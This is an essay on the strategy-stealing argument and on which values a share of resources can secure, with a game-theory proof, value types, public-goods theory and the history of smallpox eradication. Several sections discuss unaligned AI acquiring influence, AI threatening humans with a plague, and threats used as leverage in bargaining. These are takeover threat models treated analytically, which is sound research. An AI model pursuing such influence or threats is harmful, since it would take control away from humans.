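# Values about the whole world and the limits of strategy-stealing

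## What does the strategy-stealing argument promise?

The strategy-stealing argument is about long-run competition between groups that want different things. It holds that a group with a given share of the world's resources can copy whatever methods its rivals use to gain influence, and can therefore expect to keep about that share of influence over the distant future. The name comes from game theory, where a player "steals" a strategy by working out what the opponent could do in the same position and doing that. AI safety researchers took up the argument to understand how the future would go if most powerful AI systems served human purposes and a few did not.

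How much the strategy-stealing argument offers a group depends on what the group wants. Suppose two groups each control a quarter of the world's land, energy and machinery, and the remaining half belongs to people who intend to keep running factory farms. One group, the gardeners, wants as much garden as possible on its own land. The other, the abolitionists, wants to end factory farming everywhere, a common wish and one of the opening examples in *Moral public goods are a big deal for whether we get a good future* (Forethought, 2026). The gardeners plant their quarter and get a quarter of the gardens they could have had with the whole world. The abolitionists close every factory farm on their quarter, but the farms elsewhere continue. If they had only wanted fewer animals in factory farms, their quarter would have done some good. Because they want the practice to end everywhere, they have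 achieved none of their goal, despite controlling as much as the gardeners.

Gardens and the end of factory farming are final values, which people want for their own sake. Land, energy, machinery and computing power are resources, which people want for what they can do with them. A group's share is the fraction of all usable resources that it controls. The gardeners hold an own-territory value, which depends only on what happens in the part of the world they control. The abolitionists hold a universalist value, which depends on what happens everywhere, whoever is in control. A group's guaranteed value is the most that its share lets it ensure whatever the others do. For the gardeners this is a quarter of all possible gardens, and for the abolitionists it is nothing.

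For most of history, nobody could make their values last, so there was little point in asking how groups might divide the whole future. In *The strategy-stealing assumption*, AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2019) gives the example of a 16th-century noble with very specific wishes about later centuries and no clear way to act on them. Christiano considers the drift of values over generations the most obvious and important way strategy-stealing has failed in the past. Transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did, could end this drift. Christiano saw a good chance that machines would make most decisions within 60 years, in which case people could choose whether to hand over control to successors with other values.

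The amount to divide could also become very large, and an early lead might settle who gets it. *Space governance*, by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, argues that the scale of the accessible universe makes it enormously important what people eventually do with it. A reader of *3 stages of competition for the long term future*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes an economic argument that an actor who starts with more than half of all resources, and does not trade, would gain a larger and larger fraction of world output. A Forethought podcast episode from November 2026 discussed whether the United States could use its lead in rocket launches to lock rivals out of space, and why SpaceX could give the country around 99% of the world's launch capacity once its Starship rocket is flying. Other pieces that Forethought published that autumn include *Could a first mover lock everyone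 out of outer space?* and *Paths to extreme power concentration*. There is little direct evidence to test these arguments about what might happen, but they explain why people now ask who would end up with how much.

### Coalitions that copy their opponents

The mathematical core of the argument comes from Jessica Taylor's post *strategies for coalitions in unit sum games*. She asks how much power a group can be sure of when it does not know which ways of seeking power will work.

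Her model has n players, and each player i chooses an action Aᵢ. An unknown fact about the environment, X, may affect how well the actions do. A rule then gives player i a quantity of shares, sᵢ(X, A₁, …, Aₙ). The game is *unit-sum* if each player's shares are never negative and all the shares always add up to 1, so the players cannot change the total. It is *symmetric* if the players' identities don't matter, so that two players who swap actions also swap shares. A coalition is a set of players who choose their actions together, possibly at random, and its *policy* is the probability it gives to each combination of actions.

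Suppose a coalition contains at least the fraction (k − 1)/k of the players, for some whole number k greater than 1, and knows the policies of the players outside it. Taylor proves that the coalition then has a policy that gives it at least (k − 1)/k of the shares in expectation, whatever X turns out to be.

1. Treat all the outsiders as one opposing coalition, since they can do nothing separately that they could not also do together.
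2. The large coalition is at least k − 1 times as big as the opposing one. Divide it into k − 1 groups, each of the same size as the opposition, and let any leftover players do as they like.
3. Let each group draw its actions from the opposition's own policy, independently of the other groups.
4. Each group is now in exactly the opposition's position. Because the game is symmetric, each group expects the same quantity of shares as the opposition does.
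5. There are k such equal expectations, counting the opposition's, and together they cannot exceed 1. The opposition therefore expects at most 1/k, and the large coalition gets the rest.

Suppose players 1 and 2 form a coalition against player 3, so k is 3. Everyone picks red or blue, and the players who picked the rarer colour divide the whole prize, with an equal split if all three pick the same colour. Player 3 picks red 70% of the time, and players 1 and 2 copy this policy, each choosing independently. All three pick the same colour with probability 0.7³ + 0.3³ = 0.37, and each then gets a third. Otherwise one player is alone with a colour and takes everything, which happens to each player with probability 0.21. Each player's expected share is therefore 0.37/3 + 0.21 = 1/3, so the coalition's is 2/3. The result doesn't depend on the 70% figure or the details of the game, because three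 players who choose in the same way, under a rule that ignores names, must have equal expected shares.

Copying guarantees the coalition only a minimum payoff. In this game, players 1 and 2 could do much better by agreeing that one picks red and the other blue. Player 3 then has to match one of them, and the other takes the whole prize. Taylor gives a more general construction. Each player names a number from 1 to k, and the players who named the most popular number split the prize. If a majority secretly agrees on a random number, that number is always the most popular, and each outsider has a one in k chance of guessing it. When k is 100, the outsiders together expect at most 1% of the prize, even if they make up nearly half of the players.

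The strategy-stealing argument implies that a majority will keep roughly what it has. It does not imply the same for a minority, because there are symmetric games in which a minority ends up with almost nothing. If the economic argument about an actor with more than half of all resources is right, it describes a world of that kind.

Even for majorities, the guaranteed share rises in steps. One reader of Taylor's post pointed out that coalitions of almost two-thirds of the players sometimes cannot get more than half. The colour game shows this with five players. Two of them agree that one will pick red and the other blue. If the other three all pick blue, the single red player takes the whole prize. The three do best by splitting two and one, which leaves three players on one colour and two on the other. The two share the prize, and they come from opposite sides. So three players out of five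 get exactly half, which is all the theorem guarantees them, because three-fifths lies between the steps at 1/2 and 2/3. The 99% majority in Christiano's example, discussed later, is exactly at one of the steps.

Taylor raises two worries herself. The first is that a small group can probably spy on a large one more easily than the reverse, and a large coalition may be unable to keep its plans secret. She thinks her proof survives this because the large coalition never acts as one body in it, and players need to coordinate only within groups as small as the opposition. Her second worry seems more serious to me, and she leaves it open.

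In the model, an action such as "red" is the same for everyone, but in the world the best way to gain resources depends on where an agent is and what it already has. So an action has to mean something like "a way of turning one's situation into a plan for getting resources", and she finds it unclear how anyone could infer that from another agent's behaviour and copy it.

### From the theorem to the assumption

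Christiano applies the theorem to a world in which humans control 99% of the resources and unaligned AI, meaning AI systems that pursue goals people do not share, controls 1%. Humans might hope that, in expectation, at least 99% of the universe's resources will end up serving things they like. If they divide into 99 groups, and each group acquires influence as effectively as the AI, then by symmetry each ends up with as much as the AI, giving humans 99% in total.

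Christiano calls the condition "as effectively as the AI does" the strategy-stealing assumption. The assumption is that for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to influence the long-run future, a similarly sized group of humans has an analogous strategy that captures a similar amount of *flexible influence*, meaning influence whose holders can decide later how to use it. The influence must be flexible because humans do not yet know what they want in the long run, whereas an AI built to make paperclips has had its goal from the start.

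Christiano's version avoids part of Taylor's difficulty about copying. In the discussion under the post, he explains that he imagines an aligned AI using the same procedure that an unaligned AI used to find its strategy, rather than watching the unaligned AI and imitating its moves. Wei Dai replied that the unaligned AI finds its strategy by planning towards a definite final goal, and an AI that leaves the final goal to its users has no such goal to plan towards. Christiano agreed that this was the point at issue. He assumes that anyone with a good plan for shaping the distant future could rework it into a plan for gaining flexible influence.

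He has no proof of it, but he offers reasons for treating it as a default. Crudely, the long-run outcome depends on which outcomes are possible and how much weight each set of preferences carries. He thinks present decisions hardly change what is possible, because that depends mostly on distant stars. Settling space sooner would bring in more resources, but it would speed up a process lasting billions of years by only decades. Groups with different preferences should also eventually reach efficient arrangements, since otherwise there would be some change they all preferred. So, short of causing extinction, people can now mainly affect the relative weight of different preferences. That weight comes largely from resources, and gathering resources is easy to copy. An aligned AI can do what the unaligned one does and pay the money into a different account.

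Each step of the argument is open to doubt. Dai objected that coordination might be hard, especially over cosmic distances, so efficient arrangements might never come about. Taylor's theorem depends on a fixed total, which would not hold if rivals burned part of the prize in a race to reach the rest first. Christiano himself notes that a person can copy the strategy of favouring allies who share their values only if those values are at least as common, so a minority cannot copy a majority that does this. He also notes that a parliament with obscure rules might favour one set of values through manoeuvres that the other side cannot reproduce. He concludes that there is no clean argument for the strategy-stealing assumption, but that it is plausible enough to start from while looking for the ways it fails.

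Readers of the forum were more sceptical. Of the 23 whose estimates the page displays, only four gave more than a 50% probability that the assumption is a good enough approximation to act on, and the median was 28%. The sample is small and self-selected, so it is evidence of little more than disagreement among interested people. Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, accepted that humans with 99% of the resources and aligned AI would probably keep their share, and might do better by acting together to shut the unaligned AI down. But he questioned how humans would get into that position, since in the scenarios that worried him most the unaligned systems get most of the resources.

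### Keeping influence and getting a good outcome

Dai also noticed that people were using the name for two different claims. The narrow claim, which Christiano wrote down, is that a group can capture as much flexible influence as a rival of similar size. The stronger claim adds that the universe and the group's values are such that having this influence leads to an acceptable outcome. Dai admitted to switching between the two himself and suggested separate terms for them. Christiano had said he wanted the assumption for arguments of the form "under a strategy-stealing assumption, this AI would result in an OK outcome", which depend on the stronger claim.

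The gardeners can move easily from one claim to the other, because if they keep a quarter of the influence, they get a quarter of the gardens. For the abolitionists, the narrow claim could be true, with every rival strategy copied and their quarter of the influence intact after a billion years, while factory farms still cover half the world. The fixed total in Taylor's theorem is a total of resources, and her proof doesn't require that the things people value divide up along with the resources. A worldwide prohibition can't be divided, because it is met only if the prohibited thing happens nowhere.

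Christiano's doubts are mostly about the narrow claim. He lists eleven ways the assumption could fail and considers AI alignment the most important. If people can build powerful AI but cannot make it serve them, then only someone who wants paperclips can use it. He also lists human fragility, since an AI that doesn't need living people could threaten them with a plague, and the possibility that some values are easier to spread by persuasion than others. These failures take influence away from people with human values of every kind, including both gardeners and abolitionists.

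A few of the entries matter more for universalist values. Lukas Finnveden, who sorted the list in a comment, said several entries arise because the real world is not a game with a fixed total. Some groups want others to have less, and may try to shrink the total. Small groups also have less reason to contribute to things that benefit everyone, such as avoiding extinction, and can gain influence relative to larger groups by leaving this to them. Dai added the case of people who want to kill everyone, perhaps to end suffering, and Christiano agreed that those who want a barren universe have an advantage. So a universalist value can also be unusually easy to satisfy with a small share, if destruction is enough.

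Another of Dai's examples is close to the abolitionists' problem: the best strategy for gaining resources might involve creating a great deal of suffering, for instance in computer processes that can suffer. Similarly, if factory farming were the cheapest way to feed a workforce, the gardeners could adopt it and keep up, but the abolitionists would have to do what they want to end, and if they refused, their quarter might shrink. Dai also wondered whether a rival might adopt such a method on purpose, so that others could not copy it. Christiano said it was not clear to him whether that was possible.

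Universalist values may suffer most in bargaining. One of the failures in Finnveden's sorting is a threat to destroy something of value, which a group could use as a bargaining tool with unpredictable results. Groups that would rather not fight will make deals, and the terms may depend on what each side cares about as well as what it holds. Unlike the gardeners, the abolitionists care what other people do with their own resources. A farm owner who learns how much the abolitionists would give up to see his farms closed can demand a lot for closing them, or threaten to open more. The abolitionists cannot make a similar threat, because he does not care what they do on their own land.

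## Which values does a fixed share of resources satisfy?

If we ignore bargaining for now and assume that every group simply uses the resources it holds, a group's outcome depends on its own share and on what everyone else does with the rest. Let all usable resources total 1, and let s be the group's share. The group's guaranteed value, which game theorists call the maximin, is what it gets when it uses s as well as it can while the others use the remaining 1 − s in the way it would like least.

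Groups want different things, so their results need a common scale. For each group, 0 is the worst outcome that anyone could bring about, judged by that group's own values, and 1 is the best. A group that controlled everything would get 1. Considering the worst case separates what a group can count on from what it has to hope for, though the worst case is rarely the likely one, because few people would use spare resources to spite their neighbours.

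### Seven kinds of value

The gardeners can count on s, and their value is linear, since twice the land always yields twice the garden. Villagers who want a comfortable life on their own land, and have little use for more, would have a satiable value. A simple formula for it is x/(x + c), where x is the amount of resources they use and c is the amount that would leave them half satisfied. If c is a thousandth of all resources, a quarter share gives the villagers 99.7% of the value they would get from owning everything, and a 1% share gives them 91%.

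On a cosmic scale, c could be far smaller. In *No Easy Eutopia*, Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) describe a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion happy, free people living on Earth or beyond it, with no war and hardly any suffering. Someone who thinks the future could hardly be better than this needs about one solar system. The essay estimates that humanity could affect 20 billion galaxies. For someone with a linear value, an ideal society that filled the Milky Way would achieve one 20-billionth of what was possible.

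The other kinds of value mostly depend on what happens elsewhere. Suppose a group wants as much happiness as possible and doesn't mind where it occurs or whose resources produce it. These maximisers fill their own share, s, with happiness, which gives them a value of s. In the worst case the others create none, and the total stays at s. If the others spend a tenth of their resources on happiness and are equally good at creating it, maximisers with a quarter of the world end up with 0.25 + 0.075 = 0.325.

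Minimisers want as little total suffering as possible. Their worst outcome is a world in which every resource goes into producing suffering, and their best is a world with none. They can keep their own share free of suffering, so their guaranteed value is also s. But their 0.25 is bleaker than the gardeners' 0.25, because three-quarters of the worst possible amount of suffering may still occur. They also need hardly any resources to achieve it, since an empty quarter of the universe contains no suffering. They can therefore use nearly everything they own for other purposes, including paying other people to stop causing suffering.

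The abolitionists can't guarantee an end to factory farming with 99% of the world's resources any more than with a quarter, because any one group outside their control can keep it going. The farms may still close if nobody else wants to run them.

A positional value is a wish to have more than one's rivals. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), a companion essay by Moorhouse and MacAskill, gives the example of wanting more galaxy-sized art installations than a cosmic rival has. If a group wants more than everyone else put together, it can be sure of success if and only if it has over half of all resources. If a group with share s cares about the size of its lead, its result depends on s − (1 − s), which becomes s when rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Either way, what one rival gains another loses, so two groups that both want to be ahead can't both be satisfied.

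The last kind of value rises faster than resources do. Wei Dai gives an example from physics. Computing produces entropy, roughly waste heat, which has to be stored somewhere. A given mass can hold the most entropy as a black hole, and that maximum grows with the square of the mass. A group that wants as much computing as possible could get up to four times as much by gathering twice as much matter into one black hole. With a share s of the matter, its guaranteed value is s², so a quarter of the matter gives it only a sixteenth of the possible computing. Four such groups with a quarter each would do much better to pool their matter and divide the computing equally, since each would then get a quarter of it.

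Moorhouse and MacAskill think moral views on which value rises faster than resources are very implausible. Dai's example doesn't need such a view, because the group can value computing linearly while physics makes the amount of computing grow with the square of its resources. A note in Forethought's combined edition of the essays assumes that returns to scale become constant once a civilisation is large enough. If Dai is right about black holes, that assumption could fail.

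In the table, c is again a thousandth, and the satiable formula is scaled so that owning everything counts as 1.

| Kind of value | Example | Guaranteed value | With s = 25% | With s = 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own-territory, linear | As much garden as possible on one's own land | s | 0.25 | 0.99 |
| Own-territory, satiable | A comfortable life on one's own land | s(1 + c)/(s + c) | 0.997 | Over 0.999 |
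| Linear good, wherever it occurs | As much happiness as possible | s | 0.25 | 0.99 |
| Evil to be minimised in total | As little suffering as possible | s | 0.25 | 0.99 |
| Worldwide prohibition | No factory farms anywhere | 0 unless s = 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Positional | More than all rivals together | 1 if s is over half, otherwise 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Rising faster than resources | As much black-hole computing as possible | s² | 0.06 | 0.98 |

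### When others can subtract

The maximisers and the minimisers both care about the whole universe, and both can count on s, so caring about the whole universe doesn't by itself make a share worthless. The maximisers are at least as well off as the gardeners, because nothing others do with their own resources can reduce the happiness the maximisers create.

Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that the best uses of resources probably produce far more value than almost any other use, so people aiming at something else would produce little of that value by accident. Part of their evidence is a survey in which over half of the respondents rated their most intense experience at least twice as intense as their second most intense. This is weak evidence about what future minds could feel, but the argument doesn't depend on it, because there are an enormous number of ways to use a galaxy and most of them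 aren't meant to produce happiness.

Few people who want happiness are indifferent to misery. Suppose a group counts both, and its members use 99% of all resources well, so that each unit produces one unit of good. Someone else uses the remaining 1% badly, and each unit of it does k times as much harm as a well-used unit does good. The total is

0.99 − 0.01k.

A total of 0 represents an empty universe, and a negative total is worse than that. If k is 1, the total is 0.98, and the bad use hardly matters. If k is 10, the total is 0.89. If k is 49, the total is 0.5. Moorhouse and MacAskill call a future "mostly great" only if it achieves at least half the value of the best that humanity could feasibly reach. If k is 99, the harm cancels all the good, and if k is 1,000, the total is about −9.

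More generally, a group with share s breaks even when k equals s/(1 − s). The break-even k is 1 for a group with half of all resources and only 1/3 for a group with a quarter. Increasing a share from 99% to 99.9% adds less than one percentage point of good but raises the break-even k from 99 to 999. A group that fears harm more than it hopes for good benefits from a larger share mostly because others have less.

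The size of k depends on a factual question, how much suffering a unit of resources can produce compared with happiness, and a moral one, how heavily the group weighs suffering against the same amount of happiness. Forethought raises the possibility that some bad things may take far fewer resources to make than anything that would compensate for them, and that on many views bad things count for more. If a unit of resources can produce ten times as much suffering as happiness, and suffering matters ten times as much, k is 100, and 99% of the universe is not enough. Nobody knows the factual ratio for minds that don't exist yet.

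The break-even value of k also depends on how much of the 1% goes into doing harm. If its owners devote only a tenth of it to harmful uses and the rest to things the group doesn't care about, the break-even value rises to 990. People might do harm through neglect, such as by running digital workers that suffer, or deliberately, by carrying out a threat. Forethought's essay treats threats as the more serious danger to a future divided among groups, but says its authors have not looked into them in depth.

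Satiable values need few resources, but Moorhouse and MacAskill show that whether a fixed share satisfies them depends on how a person adds up goods and bads. For example, suppose value follows the formula x/(x + 1), which stays below 1, and one future has 10 units of good and 1 unit of bad, while a second has 5 units of good and no bad. Someone who counts goods and bads jointly subtracts first, which gives 9/(9 + 1) = 0.9 for the first future and 5/6 = 0.83 for the second, so the first is better. Someone who counts them separately applies the formula to each and then subtracts. The first future then gets 10/11 − 1/2 = 0.41, which is about half as good as the second.

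Counting goods and bads separately has drastic results on a large scale. Suppose a person thinks that one solar system of common-sense utopia gets at least halfway to the greatest possible good, and that bad things work the same way. If a civilisation settles all of the roughly 10²² stars within reach and one part in 10²² goes badly, that single star system gets at least halfway to the greatest possible harm. The same fraction of the world's present wealth would be a few millionths of a cent. By this person's values, the civilisation's future is worth no more than half of the best possible one, even though it has achieved nearly all the possible good.

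So a person who counts good and bad separately comes close to wanting a worldwide ban on bad things, even if very little good would satisfy them. Counting the two jointly avoids this but has a strange result. Suppose a million galaxies of bad exactly cancel a larger number of galaxies of good, so that the universe is worth no more than an empty one. Adding one solar system of utopia would then make it mostly great. Moorhouse and MacAskill find separate counting more natural and conclude that few plausible views are easy to satisfy.

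### What abundance changes

People's values could also shift as they get richer. Forethought's companion essay sets out an argument that wealth will make people more altruistic, and then gives reasons to doubt it. The argument is that most people want some things for themselves, which quickly lose their appeal once they have enough, and some things for the world, which lose their appeal slowly or not at all. So as people get richer, we should expect them to spend more of each extra dollar on the world.

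A person's wellbeing, as they judge it, is U(x, y) = f(x) + y, where x is what they spend on themselves, y is what they spend on altruistic ends, and f flattens out as x grows. If f(x) is K times the logarithm of x, the last dollar they spend on themselves adds K/x and a dollar spent on others adds 1, so they spend on themselves until x reaches K and give away everything above it. If K is $10 million a year, someone with $100,000 a year gives nothing, while someone with $10 billion gives away 99.9%. Someone a thousand times less altruistic has a K of $10 billion, but they also give away nearly everything once their income is large enough. Forethought expects the people making decisions after transformative AI to be millions or even billions of times richer than people today.

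Moorhouse and MacAskill agree that if people decide deliberately how to use the resources of the cosmos, most of those resources will go towards whichever preferences are hardest to satiate. But those preferences may not be altruistic. Someone might want 2,000 years of bliss twice as much as 1,000 years, or 2,000 blissful copies of themselves twice as much as 1,000. Others may collect galaxies, build ever more shrines to themselves, or compete for position. People may also be devoted to an ideology that can absorb unlimited resources and has little to do with anyone's good.

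Charitable giving by the rich is not encouraging either. The world's billionaires own around $16 trillion, which would bring in about $800 billion a year at a 5% return. They give away around $50 billion a year, or 6% of that return. The $50 billion is an estimate based on two figures. People with more than $30 million gave about $190 billion in 2022, and billionaires hold around a quarter of that group's wealth.

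In a note, Forethought adds that billionaires probably reinvest most of their income, so giving may be 20–50% of what they spend. This is the fairer comparison, since the argument is about how people divide their spending and excludes saving. But even 50% of spending is far from nearly all of it. Defenders of the argument can reply that billionaires are still poor by the standards of the future it describes. Forethought expects abundance to increase the altruistic share of spending, but doesn't think most resources will go to altruistic ends.

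Abundance would also increase the number of people competing for resources who always want more. Few people besides committed altruists now want anything on the scale of galaxies, but more will as they run out of satiable wants. Forethought roughly guesses that if one person in N is altruistic when groups divide up resources, about ten in N of those with linear preferences will be. By that guess, if one person in a hundred is altruistic, about a tenth of the people with linear preferences are too, and the rest want shrines, copies of themselves or something else.

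The maximisers consider shrines wasteful but harmless. Abundance would leave the abolitionists' problem about the same size, since people want only so much cheap meat, and a population a million times richer would not eat a million times as much. Factory farming might shrink to a tiny fraction of the economy even if no farm closed. But the farms would matter less and less to their owners, which should make them cheaper to buy out.

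### Is the value of the future linear?

A group with a share s of resources gets about s of what it could achieve with all of them if its value is linear on the scale of the universe, and nearly all of it if its value is satiable on that scale. Some values that look satiable are linear in practice. Suppose someone wants the universe to contain plenty of flourishing, and thinks each addition matters less than the one before. If the universe is vast and has many other civilisations in it, humanity can change the total only slightly, and any smooth value curve is almost straight over such a small range. A quarter of humanity's resources then achieves about a quarter of the difference humanity can make. Moorhouse and MacAskill conclude that a value is satiable in practice only if it concerns the difference humanity makes and its limit is low enough to reach.

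MacAskill has since proposed a value that is linear at first and satiable later, in Forethought's draft *The Saturation View* (2026), which grew out of his work with the philosopher Christian Tarsney. The draft begins with an objection to total utilitarianism, the view that the best outcome is the one with the largest sum of wellbeing. On that view, the best use of the universe is probably to find the most efficient kind of happy life and copy it as many times as physics allows.

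MacAskill shows that this doesn't depend on the details of utilitarianism:

1. Imagine a world with a vast number of excellent lives, all of them different.
2. Raise everyone in it to the wellbeing of the best-off person. This is an improvement, because it is better for some and worse for nobody.
3. Replace everyone with a copy of the best-off person. If only levels of wellbeing matter, the new world is exactly as good as the one before it.

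On the view that only levels of wellbeing matter, the world of copies must therefore be better than the varied world. MacAskill finds this unbelievable and rejects the view. He points out that people wouldn't choose to relive their best experience forever, even if they could never get bored of it. A critic could reply that variety is valuable only because it helps people learn and hedges against being wrong about what is good. MacAskill grants some of this but still thinks the varied world is better.

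In his view, experiences occupy a landscape in which similar kinds lie close together. Each good experience brightens its own spot and, a little, the spots around it, but there is a limit to how bright each spot can get. The value of a world is the total brightness of its good experiences minus that of its bad ones.

He illustrates this with a grid of nine squares. An experience spreads its wellbeing equally over its own square and the neighbouring ones. A square that has received x units has a brightness of x/(x + 1), and the world's value is the total brightness. If 12 units of wellbeing go into one kind of experience in a corner, four squares get 3 units each and have a brightness of 0.75, so the world is worth 3. Another 12 units of the same experience raises the total only to 3.43, while putting them into the opposite corner raises it to 5.36. Copies of one kind of experience can never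 bring this world above 6, but a varied world can approach 9.

On this view, how much a share guarantees depends on how large the landscape is compared with the resources available to fill it. MacAskill's preferred version is nearly linear until there are huge numbers of near-copies. One of his example formulas stays within about one part in 10,000 of a straight line even halfway to the limit. He guesses that getting close to the limit would take trillions of trillions of different forms of life or experience. If the reachable universe could fill only a small part of the landscape, a group with a quarter of the universe could guarantee about a quarter of the possible value. If it could fill the landscape many times over, a quarter would be nearly as good as the whole. MacAskill doesn't estimate which is the case.

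The Saturation View is also universalist, since it makes no difference who creates an experience or where. Other groups' happy lives can't lower the total, but they can reduce the value a group's own share adds if those groups have already made plenty of the same thing. A group would therefore do best to make what others neglect. In an infinite universe, distant civilisations may already have filled every region of the landscape, and then nothing anyone does here would add value. MacAskill leans towards a version that allows infinitely small gains, so that adding a good life is always at least a slight improvement.

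If goodness has a limit and badness is linear, the 99% case gets worse as the universe gets bigger, because the good from the 99% levels off while the harm from the 1% keeps growing. For any k above zero, the total turns negative at some size of universe. If both are linear, doubling all resources doubles both the good and the harm, so the total keeps its sign. MacAskill dislikes combining limited goodness with linear badness because a minuscule chance of an enormous amount of suffering could then outweigh an almost certain utopia.

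The alternative is to let badness saturate too, perhaps at a lower limit much further from zero than the upper one. In *No Easy Eutopia*, MacAskill and Moorhouse called any meaningful lower limit implausible. MacAskill now accepts one as the default, but admits that it means that once there is enough suffering of one kind, more of it hardly counts. A reader of Forethought's newsletter objected that if the relevant kinds of bliss and torment are already saturated, it could be good to move infinitely many people from eternal bliss to eternal torment so that one person could eat a sweet. In the draft, MacAskill replies to worries of this sort that such cases need astronomical numbers of near-copies, where intuitions may be unreliable. He still considers the treatment of very bad worlds the strongest argument against his view.

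The minimisers can guarantee much less if badness saturates. Suppose that harm follows the villagers' formula, and that a thousandth of all resources can do half of the greatest possible harm. If the minimisers keep their quarter of the universe clear and the others fill the remaining three-quarters with suffering, the harm reaches 99.97% of its maximum. The minimisers' guaranteed value falls from 0.25 to about 0.0003. Even with 99% of all resources, they can guarantee only 0.09, because the last 1% can do 91% of the harm. The smaller the amount that does half of the harm, the closer they come to the abolitionists' position. If the suffering were more varied, the harm would saturate more slowly and the minimisers could guarantee more.

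## Can one dissenting group defeat a worldwide goal?

One farm anywhere is enough to defeat the abolitionists, but a dissenting group costs the minimisers only what happens on its own territory. The economist Jack Hirshleifer studied this kind of difference in the supply of public goods, which benefit everyone whoever pays for them. Economists had usually assumed that contributions to a public good simply add up. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, pointed out that they can combine in other ways. If n people contribute the amounts x₁, x₂, …, xₙ, the amount X that everyone enjoys may be:

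- the sum, X = x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ
- the minimum, X = min(x₁, …, xₙ), which makes it a *weakest-link good*
- the maximum, X = max(x₁, …, xₙ), which makes it a *best-shot good*.

If three people contribute 1, 2 and 3 units, the sum is 6, the minimum is 1 and the maximum is 3.

Hirshleifer illustrates weakest-link goods with Anarchia, an imaginary low-lying island threatened by a rising sea. Each islander can build a dike along their own stretch of coast, but the water comes in over the lowest dike and floods the whole island. Everyone therefore has only as much protection as the least careful islander provides.

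People who act separately tend to provide too little of a public good. Hirshleifer showed that this shortfall is considerably smaller when the smallest contribution sets the level of the good (a weakest-link good) than when contributions add up, and larger when only the largest contribution counts (a best-shot good). An islander who skimps on his dike floods his own fields, so he can't rely on his neighbours' work. Hirshleifer thought this explained why people are unusually unselfish in disasters, when a community may survive only if everyone does their duty.

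In a two-person version, building a dike costs each islander 1, and each gets a benefit of 2 if both build, for a net gain of 1. If only one builds, the builder loses 1 and the other gets nothing. When both build or neither does, no one gains by switching alone. Each will build if they trust the other to do the same.

The economist Michael Brooks points out in *Weak Links in the Theory of Weakest-Link Public Goods* that flood protection in the island example isn't strictly a weakest-link good, because an owner can keep his own land dry whatever his neighbour does. Suppose two people each own half of a square island, so each has a coastline twice as long as one side of the square. An owner who doesn't trust his neighbour can also build a dike along the border between them. He then builds three side-lengths of dike instead of two, and the owners together build five where four would have been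 enough.

The inner dike solves the owner's problem because he cares only about his own fields. If he also wanted his neighbour's fields to stay dry, the dike would not protect them. Similarly, the abolitionists can already keep factory farms off their own land, but a wall around it would not stop factory farming elsewhere.

### Sorting worldwide goals

The economist Scott Barrett, in *Why Cooperate?*, sorts global public goods along the same lines. Some need a single effort by one country or a few, some depend on the countries that contribute least, and some depend on the combined efforts of all countries. A review of the book gives asteroid defence and satellite navigation as examples of the first kind. One country could protect everyone by building a system to deflect an asteroid. But such goods may still be undersupplied, because each capable government would rather have another pay.

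Many goals about the whole world fit one of these rules. The minimisers' goal is a sum, since total suffering is the suffering in each group's territory added together. "No suffering anywhere" is a minimum, so the worst-behaved group decides the result. The survival of an archive of human knowledge is a maximum, because one surviving copy is enough, and a group with a thousandth of the world's resources could keep it. Someone who wants at least one galaxy to remain wild needs only one of the 20 billion that humanity might reach, if they can keep other people out of it.

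Rewording a goal can move it from one type to another. If nine out of ten countries have closed their factory farms, a campaigner who wanted no factory farms anywhere has achieved nothing. One who wanted as many countries as possible to close them has achieved nine-tenths of the goal, and one who wanted at least one country to show that people can live without them has achieved all of it.

These are different goals, though, and people won't become content just by describing their goal as the easier one. One test is whether the abolitionists would pay to close half of the world's farms if they knew the other half would stay open forever. If so, they also care about the sum.

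Many campaigners probably hold a mixture. Suppose there are ten countries, and someone gives half their weight to the fraction of countries without factory farms and half to there being no factory farms anywhere. Closing the farms in each of the first nine countries adds 0.05, and closing them in the tenth adds 0.55. Someone with mixed values and a small share can still achieve something, but the last country is in a strong position to demand payment. *Transnational public goods* (Arce and Sandler, 2001) describes similar intermediate cases, "weaker-link" and "better-shot" goods, and counts dike building among its examples.

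### The end of smallpox

The eradication of smallpox is the best evidence that a weakest-link goal can succeed worldwide. A country can control a disease within its borders, but the world can eradicate it only if every country eliminates it. Barrett explains in *Eradication versus control* that the result therefore depends on the place with the least favourable conditions.

Industrialised countries had eliminated the disease within their borders by the 1950s, but they still had to vaccinate their people and check travellers because visitors kept bringing it back. These countries would get most of the financial gain only when the last case anywhere was over.

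*Lessons and Benefits*, a chapter of the history *Smallpox and Its Eradication*, gives the main figures. When the World Health Organization (WHO) began an intensified campaign in January 1967, smallpox was constantly present in 31 countries and territories, where more than a billion people lived. The disease infected 10–15 million people a year and killed perhaps 1.5–2 million. By September 1973 it was constantly present only in Bangladesh, India, Nepal, Pakistan and Ethiopia. Pakistan stopped transmission in 1974 and the other three Asian countries in 1975. Health workers contained Ethiopia's last outbreak in the Ogaden desert in August 1976, but by then war and refugees had carried the disease back into Somalia. The last natural outbreak occurred there on 26 October 1977.

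International donors spent $98 million on eradicating smallpox, and the affected countries spent about $200 million. According to *Lessons and Benefits*, the disease had cost the world more than $1.35 billion in 1967 alone. Barrett calculates that saving that sum every year, discounted at 3%, is worth about 450 times the roughly $100 million of international spending. Including everything the affected countries spent lowers the ratio to about 150, which is probably too low because few of them spent much more than they had already been spending on control.

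Most of the $1.35 billion is a rough estimate of the earnings lost when people died. But even if we count only the $350 million a year that industrialised countries were spending on prevention, also a rough estimate, the benefits were about 39 times the full cost. Barrett calculates that the United States alone would have gained 50 times what it spent if it had paid the whole international bill.

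The campaign still came close to failing. The World Health Assembly, WHO's governing body, only narrowly approved the first special budget of $2.4 million. An earlier attempt to eradicate malaria had disappointed donors, and many gave only token help until 1974, when Sweden and others began making large contributions. In *The Smallpox Eradication Game*, Barrett (2007) finds this puzzling, because theory suggests that neither eliminating the disease nor financing the effort should have been vulnerable to free-riding.

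Checking that everyone had complied was a separate task. Smallpox was unusually easy to detect, since it caused a distinctive rash and had no known animal host. Even so, WHO did not know for certain until 1972 that the disease had become established in Iran in 1970 and in Iraq in 1971. Before the world could safely stop vaccinating, 22 international commissions visited 63 countries to look for hidden cases, at least two years after the last known one.

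### When everyone wants the same result

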